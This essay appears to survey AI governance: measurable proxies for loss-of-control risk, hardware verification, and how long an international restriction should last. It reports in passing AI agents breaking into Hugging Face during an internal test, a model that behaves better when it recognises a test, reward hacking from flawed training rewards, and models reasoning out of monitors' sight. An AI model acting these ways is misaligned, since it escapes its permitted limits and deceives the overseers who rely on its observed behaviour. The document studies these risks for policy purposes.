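A citizens' assembly could decide how much risk people will accept, but auditors have no direct way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of this risk "nascent". Researchers have no settled way to test whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass the test. An agreement therefore has to limit something measurable that tends to rise with the risk.

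Negotiators could limit training compute, pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training), scores on capability tests, or the share of AI research done by AI. A developer could stay within any one of these limits and still build a dangerous system.

| Stand-in for danger | What it captures | What it misses | How to comply without being safer |
|---|---|---|---|
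| Training compute | The physical scale of a training run | Better algorithms | Get more capability from the same number of operations |
| Pretraining loss | How well the basic model predicts | Skills added by later training | Train a weaker basic model much harder afterwards |
| Capability scores | What the finished model can do in tests | Abilities that the tests leave out | Improve dangerous skills that barely affect the score |
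| AI's share of AI research | How close a company is to recursive self-improvement | How fast the research is going | Have staff approve work they don't understand |

### Training compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of technical controls, gives three reasons why compute is popular with regulators: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can deny people access to chips, and the size of a run can be expressed as a number.

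Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on that number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP grows in effect as follows:

value of the cap after three years = 10²⁴ × 6³ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A developer who obeyed the cap throughout could then build a model that would have taken 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the start, about ten times what GPT-4 used. A model that would have needed 10²⁴ FLOP at the start would need only 4.6 × 10²¹. This is less than half the threshold for MIRI's monitoring, so its inspectors would not examine the run.

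The calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving sixfold a year under the cap. They might improve more slowly, because researchers need computing power for experiments and MIRI's draft would also forbid much of the research. If efficiency instead rose tenfold every two years, an estimate cited in a 2023 review of possible AI institutions, then after three years a training run at the cap would achieve what took about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. Progress could also be faster than sixfold a year, because a cap gives companies a reason to focus on algorithms and AI now does some of that work.

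Training-compute thresholds can miss frontier models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some used far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). California and New York both set their thresholds at 10²⁶. McCandlish said that relying on this figure alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, although it expects the change to affect it more than most competitors because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

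*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that lawmakers were relying on the scale of initial training just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer before they answer. Lowering the threshold for initial training would cover more models, but lawmakers would still be relying on the scale of that training.

McCandlish's disclosure also poses a problem for Plan A, which would publish algorithms on the assumption that inspectors can monitor every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. backslashN (2026) suggests in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to do so, or may soon be. A secret project with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

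The secret project would still need more than one successful run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and later training use so much of it (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that a claim about "most" Claude models leaves room for the largest ones to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. But Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run. If so, a cap on individual runs would miss much of the danger, while a limit on the company's total computing power would still slow its research.

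### Pretraining loss

A language model first learns by predicting text. It gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Researchers calculate it on text that they kept out of training:

loss = −(average of ln p), where p is the probability given to the correct token

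perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives the correct token a 50% chance every time has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed on November 22 that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. In his view, most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Companies would agree on common limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki did not say who would judge whether companies had met it.

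Loss has some practical advantages over ordinary tests. It summarises many abilities in one number, and models don't quickly reach a maximum score. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practises tasks and software rewards its successes. This matters if models become dangerous during that stage.

OpenAI published its loss figures for 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached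 0.732 by November. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later, so companies that wanted a limit there would have to agree on it almost immediately.

It is hard to know whether 0.70 is the right place to stop. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI also measured its models on a small sample from its own codebase, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the sudden improvement might partly reflect newer models' heavier training on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested open models on code, web text and other material and found that the choice of text made little difference to the relationship between loss and capability. That makes Ord's explanation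 less likely, though Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models.

### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki on December 4. He published Anthropic's loss figures, called loss an excellent research tool, and gave three reasons it would make a poor limit by itself. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable because each company uses its own data and units.

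His first objection is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. He used losses published by OpenAI and scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) also reports.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
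| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

These examples date from a period when most progress came from later training. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In 2026, loss fell quickly at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's went from 0.250 in April to 0.225 for its best internal model in November. A loss limit would therefore restrict companies more now than in 2024.

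Ivanov's study gives a rough idea of how much a loss limit could slow progress. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability scores at a given loss rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. Progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Halving it would cancel the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic, but companies barred from improving the first stage would probably put more money into the second.

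Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make loss look worse than it is. They could change how they finish the first stage of training, or train the model on a different objective, without weakening the product they sell. Customers do not pay for low loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by raising it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity as soon as a Z appears in the test, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but might struggle to tell whether a developer had chosen an unusual training method in order to raise the loss.

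The third objection is that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments, and a mistake in the rewards of even one can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. Kaplan also compared four Claude models that went through the same later training, and those with stronger base models misbehaved less in automated tests. The misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest.

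Four models are not much evidence, and 机器之心 reports that Kaplan himself cautioned that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so its better score may partly reflect better behaviour under observation. Separately, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. Kaplan accepts this, but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

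The objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki did not propose that. His post also called for other measurements and listed progress outside the first stage of training among its known weaknesses. Larsen and colleagues think existing basic models may already be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher through later training, but they would still welcome the limit if a reasonable third party enforced it. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better algorithms that their companies could not use, and that a company that left the agreement, or a spy who stole the algorithms, could then catch up very quickly.

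### Capability scores

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements: an overall capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the results on internal models. Companies would also wait some days before using a new frontier model in capability research, as Amodei has proposed.

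A capability score reflects everything a model has learned, at any stage, and is harder to fake than loss. A company that wants a low score has to sell a worse product or deliberately misreport the results, and Kaplan expects auditors to catch misreporting more easily.

The score still depends on how the evaluator runs the model. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup but OpenAI's models only in their public form, so an agreement would need one procedure for everyone. A developer learns the score only after training, when somebody could already steal the model.

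A single score can hide a dangerous specialisation. If an index gives equal weight to 20 skills, a 40-point gain in AI research alone raises a model's overall score by only two points. A score also describes only one copy of a model, while about 1,200 agents used the message board before the Hugging Face break-in. Limits on particular skills, such as hacking or evading monitors, would deal with specialisation, but a developer could still run more copies.

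### AI's share of AI research

People who fear recursive self-improvement would prefer to measure it directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes three metrics: how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people can oversee and interrupt AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic released a snapshot of its own figures and plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor them.

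The first metric indicates the danger that Amodei's speed limit is meant to prevent, but it does not measure how fast the research is going. If AI did half the work in a small laboratory and a quarter in one ten times as large, the second would have five times as much automated research. A company could also lower the share attributed to AI by asking employees to sign off on experiments they had neither designed nor understood. The oversight metric helps here because it measures whether people could intervene in what the agents do.

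Outsiders would struggle to check such figures. METR found that some of the redactions in its study of Anthropic were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Computing power leaves clearer records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips, classify it, and publish a report of the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The report would also describe a random sample of the projects that the company said did not improve capabilities, and a third-party auditor would verify it all. In their example, a company cuts capability research from about two-thirds of its compute to 20% and uses about half of its compute to serve customers.

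Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, which could rent computing power elsewhere or label capability work as something else. They estimate that additional checks could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%, nearly a third more than the limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful projects as capability research, because wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than missing one that speeds up AI. That would make cheating harder, but some safety research would lose computing power.

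### What hardware can reveal

All these measures rely to some extent on what companies report. Even for training compute, Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check a developer's figure. The survey describes 20 hardware mechanisms that might help and rates how close each is to use. The table shows some of the most important ones.

| Stage | Mechanism | What it could do | Main weakness |
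|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Show who used how many chips, and for how long | Omits privately owned data centres |
| Exists | Power monitoring | Find large clusters of chips | Cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation |
| Tested with cooperative users | Software that classifies computing jobs | Pick out AI training | Nobody has systematically tested it against disguise |
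| Needs more engineering | Identity checks on cloud customers | Show who is behind a large job | Customers can split work between providers |
| Proposed, no working prototype | Secure counters inside chips | Count operations and stop at a limit | Would take years to develop and spread |
| Among the least mature | Cryptographic proof of training | Confirm a developer's account of a run | Not ready for a treaty |

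The classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but most alarms can still be false if training jobs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training, and the software is wrong about 5% of each group. It flags 95 training jobs and 495 other jobs, so only about one alarm in six is correct. Inspectors could investigate the alarms, but a government hiding a project would try to disguise its training as ordinary work.

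Counters inside chips would give much better evidence. One design puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, and each block stops the chip from working when its licensed allowance runs out. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up only about 0.5% of the transistors on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A second design seals the AI chip and a separate guard processor in one enclosure. This is easier to protect, but one successful attack defeats it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The cheapest option would adapt counters that H100s already have to help programmers find faults, but someone who controls the chip's built-in software could interfere with them.

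Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and another four years to put it into enough chips. If they started in December 2026, it would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A treaty negotiated as quickly as New START would be in force by late 2028, so its inspectors would have to work without this metering. Plan A's chips that stop working without a code from a rival country rely on similarly immature technology. The delay is also a strategic problem, because governments can impose such features most easily while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, which Ansari expects to change.

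Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering rather than try to make tampering impossible, because a state with enough time and money could probably defeat any protection. The IAEA uses seals and cameras in much the same way. Evidence of tampering is useful only if the other government notices it in time and is willing to respond.

### Limits that rival states could check

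With present tools, the United States and China could most credibly check limits on the number and location of chips in large data centres. Each government could check the other's declarations against separate evidence from factory and sales records, power use, satellite images and visits. It could also use power data to check that a declared data centre had shut down, since idle chips use much less electricity.

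A cap on individual training runs is harder to check, especially if the cap is low. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 7,900 chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and about 79 could reach 10²⁴. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding the larger cluster, but the smaller one could fit in an ordinary office building. Lowering the cap to keep up with better algorithms would therefore make cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would also need continuing access to large declared data centres and their records, because the same chips can do permitted or forbidden work.

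Verifying limits on a model's loss or capabilities requires access to the model. In principle, two governments could run a declared model on an isolated computer that both had examined, test it with questions the developer had never seen, and release only the score. A hash of the weights could show that the developer later used the same ones. These checks would not reveal a better model that a country had not declared. The developer would also fear that the inspectors might steal the weights.

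AI's share of research is the least suitable basis for an agreement between rivals, because a foreign inspector would have to read research records and interview staff to judge how much of the work AI had done. Few governments would allow that at their leading AI companies. A domestic regulator could demand this access, as could evaluators under a law like the one Amodei proposes.

Washington and Beijing could therefore agree on a chip limit, check each other's compliance, and leave the finer limits on loss, capability and automated research to their own regulators. Each would have to trust the other's regulator to enforce those finer limits, but the chip limit would reduce the damage a dishonest regulator could do. This protection would weaken each year as algorithms improved, unless the two governments kept lowering the chip limit or also controlled research on algorithms.

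## How long a restriction should last

Better algorithms weaken any limit on chips, so governments that adopt such a limit have to decide how long they need it to work. Amodei hopes to gain one or two years, Plan A proposes 10, ControlAI proposes 20, and the Sanders bill proposes a permanent ban. Each year of delay gives researchers time to reduce the danger, but it also postpones any benefits of a safe superintelligence for people alive now. The right length depends on how quickly the danger falls and on whose interests count.

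### The case for being able to stop

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in March 2026. He argues that making each generation of AI safe takes time, and that in some realistic scenarios developers won't have enough of it unless they slow down. In his view, anyone who accepts that such scenarios exist but opposes ever slowing down has no plan for surviving them. He therefore wants governments and companies to build "the brakes" now, before they know whether they will need them.

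Like Landemore and Tang, Carlsmith thinks that rivals who trust each other to hold back may both prefer to do so. Suppose a government puts the chance of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Racing against a rival that holds back would then add 40 percentage points to the risk, which may well outweigh the benefit of getting there first. He concedes that a government would race anyway if it considered loss of control a fantasy.

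Carlsmith also concedes that an international restriction carries risks. It could concentrate power, especially if governments merged AI development into one project or if one country enforced the rules through military dominance. Democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. The world would also remain exposed for longer to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a safe superintelligence might help prevent. At some point another year of waiting adds more danger than it removes, so he objects to advocates who would keep a restriction until somebody formally proves that AI is safe.

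Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developers stopped advancing, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a newer estimate that the computing power needed falls sixfold a year, which would shorten these times to about 15 months and two and a half years. These figures assume that the restriction does not slow the search for better algorithms.

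The length also depends on how people would use the time. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can do most of the alignment research, so a few years might be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would rather make people more intelligent first and have them do the research. Scientists would have to develop the technique, create the enhanced people and wait for them to do the work. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, so a five-year restriction would be of little use for that plan.

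### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure ageing and most diseases. He asks what launch date would be best for people already alive, leaving out future generations.

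Bostrom assumes that these people have 40 years left on average. After a safe launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would lengthen the average life whenever:

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The figure is so high mostly because of the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

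Waiting is a third option. In the next version of the model, safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year while people continue to die from other causes. The delay that gives existing people the most years of life is:

best delay = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which that risk falls. The death rate is m₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5% a year) and m₁ afterwards (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, launching immediately is best.

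With an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% of its value each year, and 3.9 years if it falls by 50%. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that launching immediately is better. The best delay is longest when the initial risk is high and falls at a moderate rate.

Bostrom thinks a pause would be most valuable after developers have a system capable enough to matter but before they fully deploy it, because researchers could then study that system directly. In one of his scenarios, developers reach this stage in five years and the risk starts at 50%. The best pause is then 1.3 years, after which safety research becomes much less productive. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This approach depends on developers being able to contain the system while they study it, but OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during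 an internal test.

### What one year of delay costs

A simpler calculation shows what a year's delay has to achieve. Suppose that:

- eight billion people are alive, and 60 million of them die each year;
- a safe superintelligence would prevent every death from the day of its launch, and an unsafe one would kill everyone;
- each death counts equally, and people who are not yet born do not count;
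- the risk is 20% today and would be 19% after a year of safety research.

Launch now: 0.20 × 8 billion = 1.6 billion expected deaths

Launch in a year: 60 million + 0.19 × 7.94 billion ≈ 1.57 billion expected deaths

The one-year delay saves about 31 million lives on average. It is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points, from 20% to below 19.4%. Carlsmith thinks research could easily achieve reductions of roughly this size for some years, though perhaps not for decades. This is a judgement, because nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk of extinction.

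The best total delay varies greatly with the assumptions. In every row of the table below, the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% of its value each year. The first four results are Bostrom's, and the last two come from the same kind of calculation with different death rates or aims.

| What counts | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Years of life for existing people | 8 months |
| The same, with future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years |
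| The same discount, with life twice as good after the launch | None |
| The same again, with each extra year of life worth less than the last | 1.1 years |
| Years of life for existing people, at today's actual death rate | About 11 years |
| Humanity's survival, including future generations | About 29 years |

Discounting future years favours a longer delay because the centuries of life that superintelligence might add count for less. If life would be much better after superintelligence, that favours an earlier launch. So does giving priority to the worst off, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch. People would lose less by waiting if good anti-ageing medicine were developed without superintelligence.

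The fifth row uses a death rate of 0.75% a year, or 60 million people out of eight billion. Bostrom's 2.5% would give a life expectancy of 40 years if people died at the same rate at every age, but death rates are low among the young and rise with age. Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high. He is right for short delays, where the loss is the number of people who die while waiting. For a delay of a decade, the best figure would be somewhat above 0.75%, because today's population would age. Even with the discount and the better life included, the lower death rate gives a delay of 2.4 years, while Bostrom's gives none.

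In the last row, the only goal is the survival of humanity. The calculation uses Carlsmith's figure of a 0.1% chance each year that something other than AI destroys civilisation, and assumes that a safe superintelligence would remove this danger. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk from AI falls to about 0.9%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Counting future people therefore justifies a much longer delay, but not necessarily an endless one.

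Bostrom's choice to consider only existing people drew strong criticism. Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that most people would reject the gamble if asked, and that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A reader of the online version of Bostrom's paper objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. Another replied that people's behaviour suggests they care mainly about relatives and friends who are already alive. Bostrom told critics that, all things considered, he does not endorse the focus on existing people, but thinks it could be part of a better view.

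Governments may not have to settle this argument before choosing a delay of a few years, because in the example, waiting several years is justified at today's death rate even if only existing people count. The speed of safety research matters more. If the risk fell by only 1% of its value a year, launching immediately would again be best for existing people, even at the lower death rate.

### Writing the end of an agreement

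A treaty cannot simply state the result of such a formula, because the parties cannot measure the risk and will learn more about it over time. Bostrom found that a policy that responds to safety tests does better than a fixed launch date. In one scenario, adding tests lengthened the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, adding tests shortened the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years.

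*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how an agreement could include conditions for relaxing or ending it. Its example is a compute cap agreed by China and the members of NATO, who cannot switch off one another's chips, while some weaker AI powers remain outside the agreement. Meeting a relaxation condition would raise the cap, probably in several steps, while meeting a termination condition would end the agreement permanently.

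Finke judges the possible conditions by four criteria, in this order:

1. **Accuracy:** the parties can meet the condition only if the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to game it.
2. **Sovereignty:** each country keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
3. **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether the parties have met the condition.
4. **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

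The order assumes that governments expect large economic benefits from AI and fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments might put sovereignty first.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Low to medium |
| Fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
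| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It scores highest on accuracy, but somebody has to decide how much is enough. Finke cites an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the public was allowed to try, several people managed it within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have relaxed its limits too early.

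The last two conditions have their own problems. Someone who wanted to keep the restriction could cause AI incidents on purpose, and a country whose participation in the global project was required could block relaxation by staying out.

Finke surveyed eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment, and found none in which meeting specific goals would end the whole treaty. Most of the exit rules deal with countries that want to leave early. START lasted 15 years and let either side withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but the United States left it in 2002. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many other members still do not recognise its withdrawal.

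The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer offers a more hopeful model. Its members committed to research, then agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would reverse this order for AI, which develops much faster than the ozone layer thins. Restrictions would start at once, and the parties would work out the conditions for relaxing them later.

### Two hard cases

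Suppose that, after several years, half the experts think researchers have solved alignment and half do not, or that a country outside the agreement is about to match its leading members. The main options would work out as follows.

| Condition | Experts split on alignment | A non-signatory catches up |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | The limits stay until every party agrees to end them | Members must obey or argue that circumstances have fundamentally changed |
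| Fixed term | Governments decide at the end of the term | Members may fall behind before the term ends |
| Withdrawal | A government that trusts the optimists may look for a pretext to leave | Members can respond, but the agreement may collapse |
| Progress in preparedness | The voting rule decides the outcome | The limits stay, because AI is no safer |
| Conditions written later | Governments may never agree on the conditions | Members need a separate way out |

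No option resolves the experts' disagreement. A simple majority rule would let 11 experts out of 20 relax the limits over the objections of nine who expect disaster, while a unanimity rule would let one pessimist keep the limits indefinitely. The experts would also need to see how new systems work, and Carlsmith warns that the United States would expect China to learn anything it showed to an international body with Chinese staff.

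Raising the cap in small steps would limit the harm from a wrong decision. Before each increase, experts could write down what they expect to happen, and governments could stop if the pessimists' predictions came true. Carlsmith similarly wants each new level of AI to meet its own safety standard. This approach works if signs of danger appear gradually, but not if a system behaves well until it is too powerful to stop.

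For the second case, Finke recommends letting countries withdraw with four months' notice. This is based on how quickly an outsider that had obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap could build a data centre. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale centre is 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four. A member that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 agreements.

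The calculation does not allow for delays in detection. If intelligence agencies noticed the construction two months late, the outsider could start training two months before the members were free to respond. The calculation also fits a high cap better than a low one, because at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP an outsider might not have to build a large data centre. Finke acknowledges that smaller facilities could take less time to build. If there were no serious outside competitor, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

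Finke's final recommendation combines several of these options. The agreement would last five years. A new organisation, set up at the start, would propose conditions for relaxing the restriction, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic harm to society. The parties would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could withdraw early after extraordinary events.

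This works better when a competitor emerges than when experts disagree. Whatever divided the experts would probably divide the governments too, and an extension also requires agreement, so one member that wanted to resume development might be able to let the limits lapse. Finke suggests that approval from a chosen group of signatories could be enough to move to the next phase. That would prevent a deadlock, but countries outside the group would have less reason to sign.

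### Permanent by accident, or over too soon

Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could become what he calls a "permaban". Each time the end date arrived, officials might decide that a little more caution would do no harm. Those officials might also always be people who are neither very old nor very ill, and so stand to gain from waiting. The 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* likewise says there is a considerable chance that society would end up with an indefinite ban in practice.

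Early collapse looks more likely for an agreement between rivals. If the yearly risk of collapse stays constant at the level implied by the AI Futures Project's estimate for Plan A, an agreement has a 71% chance of lasting Finke's five years, a 62% chance of lasting seven, and a 25% chance of lasting ControlAI's 20. A long restriction may still be worth attempting, but governments should schedule the most useful safety work for its first few years.

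Stronger enforcement makes a restriction less likely to collapse but more likely to become permanent. Bostrom points out that when a leading company slows down alone, its pause ends once competitors catch up. Under a tightly enforced global ban, nobody could continue development elsewhere and show that the restriction had become unnecessary. An automatic end date would force governments to justify each renewal, but it would also give a reluctant member a regular chance to leave.

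If governments cannot agree on whether to extend a restriction, the default should depend partly on which mistake they could correct later. If they keep the limits too long, superintelligence might come too late to save some people, but a later government can still lift the limits. If they lift the limits too soon, they may be unable to reimpose them. *The Closing Window* (2026), by MIRI researchers, examines developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. Anyone who puts the risk of losing control of AI at 10% or more therefore has good reason to want the limits to continue by default, with short renewals and a right to withdraw. Someone who puts the risk well below 1% has more reason to fear that a ban will remain through inaction than that it will end too soon.

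## Which assumptions justify which policies

Many disputes between frameworks, such as whether limits should continue by default, arise from different assumptions. It therefore helps to know which assumptions each policy depends on and how much of the policy is still justified if one of them is wrong. Two earlier comparisons are a good starting point. One identifies the assumptions behind existing proposals, and the other examines how four broad strategies could fail.

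### How CSET finds a proposal's assumptions

Mina Narayanan, Jessica Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, define an assumption as a condition that must be true for a proposal to work. They wrote the report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Their method splits each proposal into four parts: why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. They then ask three questions:

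1. Which risks matter, and who should have the main responsibility for oversight?
2. Can the people who receive each task actually do it?
3. Would the proposed tools achieve the proposal's aims?

A plan for independent audits assumes that enough qualified auditors exist, that companies will give them access, and that an audit can reveal the danger.

The team applied this method to five American proposals from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's approach to frontier risk, a plan by the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups, a paper by 24 scholars, California's vetoed SB 1047, and a framework by four US senators. All five assume that safety standards, disclosure by companies, and information sharing among developers, users and governments are useful. Four assume that the government has enough technical talent, and four assume that independent auditors have the capacity and access they need.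 The proposals agree much less about techniques such as watermarking AI output, preventing the theft of models, and monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power.

Some assumptions appear in only one proposal. OpenAI's proposal assumed that companies can best manage risks when they deploy a model, which looks doubtful after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. SB 1047 assumed that a developer can shut a model down completely, which is realistic for a closed model but not for one whose weights people have downloaded. Assumptions about capacity can also fail quickly. OpenAI's plan relied on a team to align superintelligence, but the company later disbanded that team.

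Mina Narayanan and colleagues caution that a proposal that doesn't mention an assumption has not necessarily rejected it. They left out the question of when to govern because the proposals rarely discussed the order of their measures. Their comparison therefore omits forecasts and schedules, on which the five families disagree most. None of the five proposals would halt frontier development or rely on a treaty, so their agreement on disclosure provides little evidence about whether supporters of a ban and of a race could agree on anything.

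### MIRI's four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rates the dangers of each.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad rule, such as a global dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
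| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher favour the halt. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere. They would not have to use it at once. If they used it, they would deal with any immediate emergency, pause development for months or years, and then prepare a moratorium that might last decades. The plan needs broad political agreement and a way to detect forbidden work. It could fail if better algorithms let people do that work on unmonitored chips, or if someone used the controls to seize power.

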